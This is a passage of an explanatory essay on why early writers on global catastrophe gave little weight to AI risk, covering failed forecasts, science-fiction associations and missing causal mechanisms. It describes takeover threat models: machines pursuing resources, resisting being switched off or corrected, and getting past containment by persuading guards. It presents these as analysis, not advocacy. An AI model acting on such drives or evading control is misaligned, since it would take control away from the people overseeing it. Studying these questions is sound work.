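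After several months of email, the panel's members met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs published the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that examined these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The chairs wrote that the biologists' field had been moving fast, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

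Despite their scepticism, the panel's members wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. But the interim report gives hardly any argument for this scepticism and no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the panel thought the chance of losing control was one in ten or one in a million.

The report came too late to influence any of the six catastrophe writers, but it is good evidence of what a leading AI researcher would probably have told them if asked.

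### The case for discounting the next date

An astronomer or a judge who writes about a dozen or more hazards can't master every field, so he has to rely partly on track records. AI researchers had raised large sums on expectations they could not meet, and Good, who named dates more often than most, had to keep moving them. The letters Lighthill received in 1972 resembled what Kurzweil was writing thirty years later. The field's own experts should also have been among the first to notice if it had been close to producing something uncontrollable, and in 2009 they were more concerned with reassuring the public.

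This argument is reasonable and may well have influenced some of the early catastrophe writers, but that is an inference. None of the six is known to have cited the field's failures as a reason for treating AI briefly, and their writing gives the idea little support. Leslie repeated researchers' predicted dates without mentioning that earlier ones had failed, and Joy and Posner took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously. Rees came closest when he referred to "flaky futurologists". But his examples of bad prediction were aircraft, nuclear energy and women in politics rather than AI, and in two of the three, people had expected too little change.

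### How much the failures should count

Failed predictions are good evidence about the people who made them and about the next few years, but weaker evidence about a whole century. A simple model shows roughly how much weaker. Suppose every year has the same unknown chance of producing human-level machines, and an outsider starts with a guess at that chance and lowers it after each year without success. By 2003, the outsider would have seen 47 such years since the Dartmouth conference, with 97 left until 2100.

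If his first guess for the chance of success in the first year is 1 in *k*, then after *n* years of failure, one standard rule gives a chance of *m* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1) for success in the next *m* years. With *k* = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, a classic method for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures. The figures are only illustrative.

| First guess for one year | By 2100, ignoring the failures | By 2100, counting them | By 2013, counting them |
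|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 8% | 1% |

The failures greatly lower only the optimist's estimate, because he expected success almost at once, and even he is left with a two-in-three chance of it by 2100. The sceptic in the last row hardly changes his estimate, because he expected 47 years of failure anyway. All three can reasonably ignore a forecast for the next few years. But none of their estimates falls below 2 per cent, the point at which AI would become a smaller risk than asteroids on the earlier assumptions, so an author who thought the chance negligible would have needed a reason other than the failures.

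The model probably gives the failures too much weight, since it assumes researchers had the same chance of success in 1960 as in 2000. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser cites a comparison that puts a 2015 Samsung phone at 2.9 million times the speed of the 704, so failure on a 704 is weak evidence about what a computer in 2050 could do.

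Some of the old failures had also become late successes by 2003. Lighthill had called the large sums spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech "wholly wasted", but by 2001 the speech recognition market was worth some $4 billion. Simon's chess forecast came true after forty years instead of ten. If Minsky's "generation" means 25 years and also takes four times as long, it ends in 2067, within Rees's century. The same correction would move Moravec's 1988 forecast of fifty years to 2188, so it doesn't always support concern about AI within that century.

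If AI researchers are poor at predicting their own field, their reassurances are less reliable too. Their known errors were mostly towards optimism about progress, so in 2009 it was fair to find a researcher who admitted to slow progress more believable than one who promised a breakthrough. But that reasoning depends on researchers continuing to err towards optimism.

Good's own predicted dates had proved wrong, but he did not think the argument depended on them. In a 1970 passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, he wrote that even if the chance of the machine coming soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility".

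### The revival and the prospect of another winter

The errors did not always fall in the same direction. From about 2012, neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, began to recognise images and speech far better than before. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Horvitz later founded a standing inquiry, which he traced to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014).

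Selman added that researchers had not predicted the advance, and that many had moved away from neural networks. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Some of the apparent failure over twenty-five years was therefore due to a shortage of hardware. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, most experts also did not expect the progress of 2022 and 2023 in language models, the programs behind chatbots. As of 2026, the field's record includes errors in both directions, so it is no longer safe to assume that the next forecast is too early.

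None of this rules out another slump. Garvy (2018) described the history of American AI from 1956 to 1996 as two booms, and remarked that busts have always followed booms. That pattern rests on two cases at most, or one if Haigh is right about the 1970s. The amount of money now at stake may make a fall more painful, but it can't be used to predict when one will come.

A bust would cut funding and probably delay human-level machines, which matters a good deal to an investor but less to someone assessing the risk over a century. The ideas behind neural networks survived the last AI winter and became the basis of the revival. The two winters lasted about six and thirteen years by the usual dating, and two more of the same lengths would take up about 19 of the 97 years in Rees's forecast period.

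## The view that machine takeover was science fiction

A writer could also regard thinking machines as science fiction, without considering the dates or the track record. Joy held this view for most of his career, and later described how he gave it up.

### How Joy changed his mind

In his *Wired* essay, Joy writes that he had "always felt sentient robots were in the realm of science fiction". In a hotel bar in 1998, he listened as Kurzweil and John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, resumed an argument from a panel earlier that day. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before, but this time he was taken aback because he respected Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the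 blind.

The main difference was that the claim now came from Kurzweil. A busy engineer can reasonably pay more attention to people with a record of building things that work, but this suggests that Joy had never rejected the idea on its merits. He also had doubts because he had helped design three microprocessors and a good deal of software without ever feeling that he was designing an intelligent machine, and he had expected chips to stop improving around 2010. In 1999 he learned that circuits made from single molecules were becoming practical, and concluded that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. That gave him a reason for concern that didn't depend on Kurzweil's reputation, although it applied only to hardware.

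Joy then asked himself why fiction had not alarmed him earlier. He had grown up on Isaac Asimov's robot stories and *Star Trek*, and he knew the Borg, a destructive hive of part-robotic creatures from the later series. He concluded that people were so used to scientific breakthroughs that they accepted each new one without question, and so missed what was different about machines that can copy themselves.

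The rest of the essay suggests another explanation, that the arguments that disturbed him were nothing like the Borg. One came from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician turned terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted in a book. Kaczynski expected people to leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. He explicitly said he was not suggesting that the machines would seize power. Another came from Moravec, who thought that robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive prices beyond what humans could afford. He compared this to the fate of South America's marsupials after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Dependence and rising prices are poor material for films, so someone who knew the danger only from films would probably not have thought of them.

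### Posner's robots

Posner's idea of the danger came more from films. His remark about chimpanzees, which MIRI quotes, meant that robots might have as little use or regard for us as we have for other primates. He recognized that a robot could be destructive without consciousness or emotions, and that carelessly programmed robots might turn on their makers. But he also imagined robots that became self-aware, reviewed their goals and refused to be "bossed around by a dumber species". A hostile libertarian review, Mises Daily's *Posner’s Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), quotes his fear that they might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". For enslavement he cited *The Matrix*, a 1999 film in which machines keep people captive in a simulated world.

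These ideas don't fit together very well. Robots with no use for people would have no reason to enslave them, and the chimpanzee comparison suggests indifference rather than resentment.

According to Mises Daily, Posner also complained that fiction led people to dismiss real catastrophes as "the stuff of science fiction", though he cited *Armageddon*, *Deep Impact*, *Outbreak* and *Terminator 3* himself. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), which introduces a radio interview with him, similarly summarises his claim that catastrophes in fiction often fail to happen, which lulls us into underrating real ones. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, took Posner to mean nearly the opposite, that novels and films sometimes make people think catastrophes more likely than they are.

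A film could plausibly make a danger both easier to picture and harder to believe in. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, drew a similar distinction in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his review of Posner's book for Issues in Science and Technology. On his reading, Posner thought people could imagine these disasters well enough, partly because of films, but had trouble with the probabilities, especially for events that had never happened.

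The evidence doesn't show that Posner fell for the bias he described, and the two explanations given for his limited attention to AI have nothing to do with science fiction. He analysed four risks in detail: asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, says that Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they needed decades of scientific advance to become a real threat, though he did give an affectionate account of *The Matrix*. If Parson is right, the timescale of "decades, not centuries" that made Posner take robots seriously also led him to leave them out of his main analysis. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor Blog, disappointed by how little attention AI got, guessed at another reason in 2005: AI was an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve.

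### A disreputable subject

Fiction could have kept AI out of serious books most directly by making the subject embarrassing. Even before computers, writers on extinction faced this problem. Beard and Torres quote H. G. Wells complaining in 1897 that if a story-writer took human extinction as his theme, reviewers would call it utterly impossible. An author who already asks readers to worry about colliding atoms and engineered plagues may not want to strain their belief further by adding robots.

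Even people who wanted to discuss the danger felt they first had to address its association with science fiction. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, reported on Joy's warning for a New Jersey newspaper under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?" The Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001), a television discussion with Joy and Kurzweil, conceded in its introduction that machines more intelligent than people might sound like science fiction, but said that "some reputable computer scientists" expected them within decades. More than ten years later, Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* still joked about the "messianic zeal" of people waiting for superintelligence and compared it to the zeal for cold fusion.

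Kurzweil made the subject more embarrassing for some readers. In an online discussion of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, one reader said that Kurzweil's writings and public persona were among the main reasons he had not taken the subject seriously for years, until he came across a more sensible presentation. Another first read about the singularity in what he remembered as Wikipedia's list of pseudosciences. Wikipedia's article on it was full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, so he dismissed the whole idea, although he already believed that AI was achievable and would have profound effects.

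These two readers are a biased sample, because people who were put off for good would not have been in the discussion. Still, the second shows that someone can accept every premise of an argument and reject the conclusion because of the ideas associated with it. Kurzweil was also an odd person to learn about a catastrophe from. Joy noticed that he described a utopia in which people gained near immortality by merging with machines, and *Our Final Invention*, a Scientific American review of a later book on the risks of AI, calls Kurzweil's overall tone "dangerously optimistic".

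None of the six early catastrophe writers said he kept his discussion of AI short to protect his reputation, though few authors would admit to that. Rees's "probably science fiction" comes closest, but he was giving his opinion of the forecast, and embarrassment did not stop him from discussing grey goo, which sounded just as fictional.

### Rebellion and badly chosen goals

Fiction can also give people who do take the danger seriously the wrong idea of how it would arise. In the usual story, machines acquire a motive that their makers never gave them. They serve people until they become conscious, resent their position and revolt. In the 1993 novel *Computer One*, as summarised in Lapham's Quarterly's *Doomsday Devices*, a global computer network that runs everything from the climate to its own maintenance decides that humanity is a threat to eliminate.

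Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried about a machine that keeps exactly the goal it was given, which is dangerous because the goal leaves out most of what its makers care about. In Bostrom's example of the mathematical problem, the machine would benefit from more computing power and the energy and matter needed to supply it. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could not finish the work. Researchers call these subgoals convergent instrumental goals because they serve almost any end, much as money is useful to people with very different plans. The machine could kill people by taking the matter and energy they need to live, without hating them or ever having wanted to be free.

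Pointing out that computers have no emotions, no pride and perhaps no consciousness is reassuring if the danger is rebellion, and Searle's reply to Kurzweil would then be quite comforting. But a machine needs none of those things to carry out an instruction too literally, so these observations don't address the danger of a badly chosen goal. A sceptic who had refuted the rebellion shown in films might therefore have sincerely believed that he had dealt with the subject.

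The remedies differ too, since someone who fears a revolt might try to keep machines from becoming self-aware, while someone who fears a bad goal has to work out how to specify a good one. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, warned in 1960 that we should be quite sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Scientific American later restated his warning as the research question of whether we can design AI systems whose goals do not conflict with ours.

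Some fiction gets the mechanism right. Wiener illustrated his warning with old tales of magic, including the sorcerer's apprentice, who tells an enchanted broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to make it stop. The house floods because the broom keeps following its instructions, not because it rebels. A catastrophe writer who wanted a familiar story to explain Bostrom's entry on superintelligence could have used this one, but films about robot armies were much better known.

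### Good stories and likely ones

A film's plot also has to hold an audience, however likely or unlikely it is. A disaster that kills everyone at once and without warning makes a dull film because a hero can do nothing about it. If people judge what is plausible by the stories they know, they will tend to underrate such disasters, which Bostrom called the good-story bias. His own example of the giant calculator is a disaster of this kind, since it is over before anyone can fight back.

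Yudkowsky described a related mistake in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They knew these stories were invented, but still used them as a starting point, as though they had happened. In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 define the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction. They trace the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

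Detail adds to the problem because it makes a story more convincing but less probable. In *Computer One*, a zoology professor discovers the network's plan and races to build a virus to defeat it. Suppose a plot like this needs five things to happen, each with an even chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole plot is then ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 per cent. A less detailed account that needs only the first two has a 25 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but a general claim is always at least as probable as any particular story in which it comes true. Someone who shows that *Computer One* is far-fetched has therefore shown very little about whether machines could cause a catastrophe in some other way.

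This also counts against the enthusiasts. A largely sympathetic reviewer of *The Singularity Is Near* complained that Kurzweil presented detailed stories about the future as predictions. The reviewer thought Kurzweil would make fewer false predictions if he described the kinds of change to expect and used the stories only as illustrations.

### Whether resemblance to fiction is evidence

The sceptics are right on one important point, that appearing in novels does not make a scenario more credible. Writers can invent catastrophes much faster than scholars can investigate them, so a survey has to leave almost all of them out. Seeing *The Terminator* is no reason to fear intelligent machines, and a survey need not include a chapter for readers who have no other reason.

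But the same argument shows that resemblance to fiction is not evidence against a scenario either. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this clear:

odds after = odds before × (chance of such stories if the danger is real ÷ chance of such stories if it is not)

Robot revolts make good plots whether or not robots are dangerous, so films about them are probably about as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it is not. Someone who put the danger at 5 per cent should therefore not change that estimate on learning that such films exist. To lower it, they would have to believe that storytellers tend to avoid real dangers. Posner's own list of films is evidence against that. It includes *Outbreak*, about a deadly virus, and *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*, about objects on course to hit the Earth, and nobody concluded from these films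 that viruses and asteroids were imaginary.

Calling a danger science fiction does little to show whether it could happen. Wells wrote about an invasion from Mars and, in a 1914 novel, about atomic bombs, and both were science fiction at the time. Readers could tell them apart only by knowing something about Mars and atoms. Similarly, readers of Leslie or Joy had to look at what AI researchers were saying, since the fears in those works came largely from researchers rather than novelists.

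The warning against fictional evidence can go too far. A blog post, *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), reports a complaint, aimed at Yudkowsky among others, that some futurists had begun to "pooh-pooh all science fiction" as an irrational way to reason about the future. The complaint has some merit, because novelists do think about the future and sometimes notice a possibility before anyone else. Researchers can then investigate that possibility, but they need evidence from outside fiction to judge how likely it is.

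### The charge since 2014

The best-known reply to the charge appeared in The Independent in May 2014, when *Transcendence*, a film about a man whose mind becomes a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction was tempting but would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history".

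Their main argument was that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than the particles in a human brain. They described machines that might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons people could not understand, though they allowed that events might not unfold as in the film. They said that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly tell it to call when it got here, but that people were treating AI in more or less that way.

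The argument from physics is a good answer to anyone who thinks such machines impossible, but it doesn't show that they are near or that they would be dangerous. The comparison with aliens, itself borrowed from science fiction, illustrates the authors' concern without adding evidence for it. The authors were also not entirely disinterested. Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted that three of the four sat on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of four institutes that the article praised for working on the problem. But the charge that machine takeover was science fiction had always been partly about reputation, and Hawking's name could lead newspaper readers to take the idea seriously, as Kurzweil's had led Joy to.

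The comparison with fiction persisted. In 2015 the sociologist Steve Fuller wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Bostrom's account of superintelligence reminded him of Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots. He thought later novelists had blended people and computers more subtly, and he asked where the cyborgs were. There is a real argument here, that people might improve themselves along with their machines and so never face a separate, superior species. Danny Hillis, a computer designer whom Joy consulted, had similarly predicted that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. The comparison with fiction can't show whether this is likely, because that depends on how fast each kind of improvement comes.

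As a boy, Joy watched *Star Trek* on television, where the crew talked to their computer and it answered sensibly. By 2026 many people routinely did the same with their own computers. The crew also travelled faster than light, which people are no closer to doing.

In 2025 Yudkowsky published a dialogue between invented characters about whether one kind of mind could safely create another, and suggested that people read it as non-fiction in a fictional frame. One reader accused him of generalising from fictional evidence, an objection Yudkowsky had earlier made himself. The reader pointed out that a writer decides what happens in a dialogue's world, so the refutations in it can look stronger than they are.

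## The view that nobody could show how an AI would cause a catastrophe

Even a reader who set aside the dates, the failed promises and the films could still ask what exactly the machine would do. The early books described a very capable machine and human extinction, but few of the steps that would lead from one to the other. Someone trained in a physical science may have found that argument incomplete.

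### Tracing a hazard from its cause

Beard and Torres call the early field's method the "etiological approach", after the medical word for the study of the causes of disease. A researcher sorts hazards by their main cause, such as an asteroid, a virus or a machine, then traces the steps from that cause to the disaster, looking for one to interrupt. Beard and Torres find this method in both Leslie and Bostrom. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of chapters by specialists, also sorted hazards by cause, into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

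Beard and Torres use nuclear war as their example of such a chain. The bombs set cities alight, and the firestorms lift soot into the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight. The ground cools, harvests fail and people starve, including in countries that no bomb has hit. The table shows this chain beside the one that Bostrom's entry on superintelligence implies.

| Step | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
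| 1 | Bombs start firestorms in cities | People build a machine far more capable than themselves |
| 2 | Soot rises into the stratosphere | The machine has a goal that leaves out human survival |
| 3 | Sunlight weakens and the ground cools | It gains the means to act on the physical world |
| 4 | Harvests fail and famine follows | People try to stop it and fail |

Each step in the nuclear chain belongs to a science with its own methods. Fire researchers can study how cities burn without knowing anything about wheat, and a mistake about soot doesn't mean the famine research has to be redone. Researchers could also use evidence from other disasters. Beard and Torres say that work on nuclear winter, as the cooling became known, drew partly on a 1980 hypothesis that dust from an asteroid had blocked the sun and killed the dinosaurs.

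The AI chain had no such support in 2002. Bostrom took the first step for granted, since his entry is about what might happen once a superintelligence exists. He gave an example of the second, a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. He openly assumed the third and didn't mention human resistance. The half of the chain that turns a faulty program into a catastrophe was therefore missing.

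The explanation of how nuclear war would cause human extinction also had gaps. Bostrom asked whether an all-out nuclear war would exterminate humankind, and conceded that its effects on the climate were not well known. Survivors might be reduced to stone-age conditions, and he couldn't say whether they would be more or less resilient than other animals. He thought it enough that nobody could be sure such a war would leave survivors. But unlike readers worried about nuclear war, those worried about superintelligence mostly did not know which experts could help narrow the uncertainty.

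### Why a missing mechanism matters

Knowing the mechanism of a hazard lets an outsider estimate its probability. This report's comparison of AI with asteroids assumed, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance that human-level machines would prove fatal. Someone could reach that figure by giving the machine a one-in-two chance of having a dangerous goal, a one-in-five chance of then gaining the means to act on it, and a one-in-ten chance of then overcoming human resistance. Another person might choose one in ten, one in fifty and one in a hundred, which gives one in 50,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of 500, and in 2002 nobody could have pointed to a measurement that favoured either.

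The lack of a mechanism also makes prevention difficult. Governments worried about nuclear winter could cut the number of warheads, aim them away from cities or store food. These measures act on different steps, so a country that fails at one can still try another. An official who read Bostrom's entry on AI would have learned that programmers should avoid giving a superintelligence the wrong goal, but not how to avoid it or what to do if they failed.

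Anyone can describe countless dangers by naming a powerful cause and a terrible result, and a survey that included them all would be useless. Requiring a plausible account of the steps between cause and result is a sensible way to keep the list short. This requirement would have excluded superintelligence even if the writer had no prejudice about robots.

This is probably the best reason examined so far for keeping an entry short. It doesn't depend on a forecast, and an author who knew almost nothing about computers could apply it fairly.

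The lack of a detailed account proves less than it seems to, though, because people can interrupt a chain of events at its first step without knowing the later ones. Posner, in a passage that MIRI quotes, grouped AI with particle accelerators and nanotechnology as possible scientific accidents. He reasoned that since technology causes these risks, slowing it down may be the right response. Joy similarly wanted to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Both remedies would sacrifice a good deal of useful research, which is a serious drawback when the danger may not be real, but neither requires knowing in detail how an AI would cause a catastrophe.

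The history of nuclear fears also counts against waiting for a mechanism before taking a risk seriously. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and the mechanism they had in mind was radioactive dust. Some scientists came to think that soot was the greater threat only in the early 1980s, and the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled its effects in the journal *Science*. For most of the Cold War, people who feared that nuclear war could destroy humanity did not know about what later researchers considered its most dangerous effect. It would have been foolish to dismiss their warnings until they found it. They did have one large advantage over Bostrom, because nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do to a city.

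### Whether the early writers held this view

None of the six early catastrophe writers is known to have said that they treated AI briefly because nobody could show how it would cause a catastrophe, so this reason is inferred. The closest statement of it came from Yudkowsky, who considered AI a serious risk. In a draft of his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that it may be tempting to ignore AI because, of all the risks in the book, it is the "hardest to discuss". There were no statistics to consult, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no precise physical model that could rule the danger out, as there is for accelerator accidents. He expected his readers to feel this temptation, but did not attribute it to any particular writer.

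Bostrom was willing to list a risk without knowing its mechanism. Seventh on his list of bangs, above accelerator accidents and asteroids, is "something unforeseen". He also thought that the particular physics accidents people had imagined were probably impossible. His main worry was that physicists, who keep discovering strange phenomena, might come across a more realistic way to destroy the world. It is therefore unlikely that he shortened his entry on AI because some steps were missing.

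Rees is a better candidate for this view. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection, he described how synthetic biology could cause a catastrophe. A fanatic, or a loner with the mindset of someone who writes computer viruses, could make a pathogen cheaply, and in a networked world a local disaster would quickly become global. His three sentences on AI include Good's remark about the last invention and advice to keep an open mind, but nothing about what such a machine might do to anyone. Rees may have found biology more urgent, since he expected people to face its dangers within ten or twenty years. But the book has a whole chapter on AI as a global risk, and the contrast suggests that he found the danger from biology much easier to picture than the danger from AI.

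### Yudkowsky's chapter of 2008

In that chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky tried to fill in the missing steps. He wrote that he had found no major works on the subject to cite as of January 2006, so a catastrophe writer looking for a mechanism a few years earlier would probably not have found much either.

Yudkowsky began by warning both pessimists and optimists against what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. An example is the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This argument goes from what the machine could do to what it will do, but gives no reason why the machine would do it. His first serious example was the claim that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. A prediction that it will do so needs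 a separate argument about the machine's goal.

He explained how an AI could cause a catastrophe by distinguishing two ways in which well-meaning programmers could fail. One was choosing the wrong thing to build. He gave the example of a programmer who instructs a machine to set up his favourite political system, believing it will make people happy. The machine might later learn that the system makes them miserable, but it would carry on because its instructions didn't include making people happy.

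The other failure is technical, and Yudkowsky illustrated it with a story about the US Army that he admitted might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks, using photographs of forests with and without them. It classified every photograph they had held back for testing correctly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs. In the original set, all the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test photographs had the same flaw, so testing did not reveal the problem.

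Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could fail in the same way as the tank network. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed in 2001 that designers train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build intelligent machines that work to increase it. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine, while weak, could produce smiling faces only by helping people. Once powerful, it might meet the same test by covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. It would have passed every earlier check, and by then it might be able to resist correction. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network does not apply in general to machines that learn from rewards. The point about testing is still serious, and it does not depend on superintelligence, because tests made in one setting may be a poor guide to behaviour in another.

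Yudkowsky appealed to human history to fill in the missing step about power. He answered the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that human intelligence produced guns. An observer of early humans would have seen soft animals with poor claws and teeth, and no hint that they would one day drive tanks. Humans beat lions and wolves by finding ways to compete that didn't depend on claws or teeth. He thought that readers underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of the difference between Einstein and an ordinary person, when the relevant difference is between a person and a mouse.

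This is a good reason to expect that a much more intelligent machine would have surprising abilities, but a weaker reason to expect that one machine could acquire them quickly. Humans took many thousands of years to get from spears to tanks, with millions of people working on the problem and passing on what they learned. A single clever human alone among lions would not have survived long. Yudkowsky, like Bostrom before him, described molecular nanotechnology as the physical means, so this step in the AI chain depended on a second technology that did not exist.

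### Fermi's pile and the speed of improvement

Yudkowsky answered the problem of time with Good's intelligence explosion, which he defended with an episode from nuclear physics. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago was stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Whether the reaction would grow depended on *k*, the average number of further splittings that each splitting atom causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, the team drew out the last control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. On the final pull it kept rising, doubling every two minutes.

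At that point *k* was only 1.0006. A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so two minutes contained about 1,200 generations, and

1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2

The average was that long only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge about ten seconds late. If a pile with the same *k* had not depended on these delayed neutrons, its reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, and nobody could have pushed a rod back in time.

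Yudkowsky concluded that slow AI research does not imply a slow AI, just as years of slow physics research led to a very fast nuclear reaction. This is a fair reply to anyone who inferred from the field's disappointing record that machines would also improve slowly once they could improve themselves, since that record is little evidence of how fast they would do so.

But the comparison helps the sceptic too. Fermi knew which layer would matter because he had a theory and could measure *k* as he went along. Nobody in 2008 had an equivalent number for machine intelligence, or knew whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder to find. If each makes the next slightly harder, the process levels off, like the pile before the final pull. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether AIs could improve themselves in a self-sustaining way. Hanson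 doubted that one project would suddenly outrun the rest of the world, and they disagreed partly about what evidence could make that believable.

### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that a system with a harmless goal may still be harmful. Whatever its design, a sufficiently advanced system that pursues goals will tend to improve itself, protect itself from damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

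Bostrom's calculator had illustrated such subgoals, but Omohundro claimed that goal-seeking systems in general would have them, which makes the second step of the AI chain much less of a coincidence. In Bostrom's entry, the catastrophe depends on the programmers making a particular blunder. If Omohundro was right, a catastrophe doesn't require an unusually bad goal, because almost any goal gives the machine some use for more resources, which people are already using.

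Omohundro's argument also connects the second step to the third by giving a reason a machine would look for the means to act. It doesn't establish whether the machine would find them. For example, a chess program that would win more often with a second computer has, on his account, a use for one but no way to get it.

The words "unless explicitly counteracted" allow for a safe design, and Omohundro ended the paper by discussing how designers could use his conclusions to create a good future. Others rejected the premise, including Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, which would make highly capable machines less of a threat. That seems too hopeful as a general rule, since plenty of intelligent people have behaved very badly.

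Omohundro presented the paper in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and it appeared in the proceedings. Most of its audience already expected such machines. Leslie, Joy, Rees and Posner had published their surveys by then, so neither reply could have influenced what they wrote.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro said exactly how a machine would defeat human resistance, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody should expect him to. When he plays chess against a stronger player, for example, he can predict that he will lose but not which moves his opponent will make, because anyone who could predict those would be at least as strong a player. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't guess the turns, but he is confident about where the car will end up.

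Chess players make this kind of prediction all the time. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−400/400)) ≈ 0.91

or about 91 per cent of the available points. The formula contains no information about openings or endgames. Someone who refused to believe it until he had seen the winning moves would be making a mistake, and so would anyone who dismissed a danger from superintelligence only because nobody could list its steps.

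The prediction that the stronger player will win works for chess because ratings come from many earlier games and the rules give the stronger player enough room to use their strength. The AI case lacks both conditions. A grandmaster playing without a queen and rooks would probably lose to a decent amateur, and at noughts and crosses even a superintelligent player can only draw with a careful child. Nobody knows which of these games a conflict between people and a superintelligent machine would resemble, and people would start with control of the factories, the power stations and the off switches.

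Critics complain that the argument then becomes impossible to test. Whatever safeguard somebody proposes, a believer can answer that a sufficiently intelligent machine would get round it, just as one could say that a sufficiently cunning demon would. If the machine is kept off the internet, the believer can say that it would persuade a guard, and if there are no guards, that it would think of something else.

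The complaint is right about the claim in its most general form, but parts of the claim can be tested on weaker machines. Researchers can check whether more capable systems get past barriers more often, whether they take actions nobody asked for when this helps them finish a task, and whether people notice in time. If capable systems reliably stayed within their instructions, Omohundro's argument would look much weaker. Tests published in 2024 and 2025 provide a little evidence, but not about whether people would notice in time.

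### RAND's three pathways

The most direct attempt to supply the missing causal chain came from the research organisation RAND. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) asked whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They again took the etiological approach, but with the AI starting chains of events that scientists in other fields already understand fairly well.

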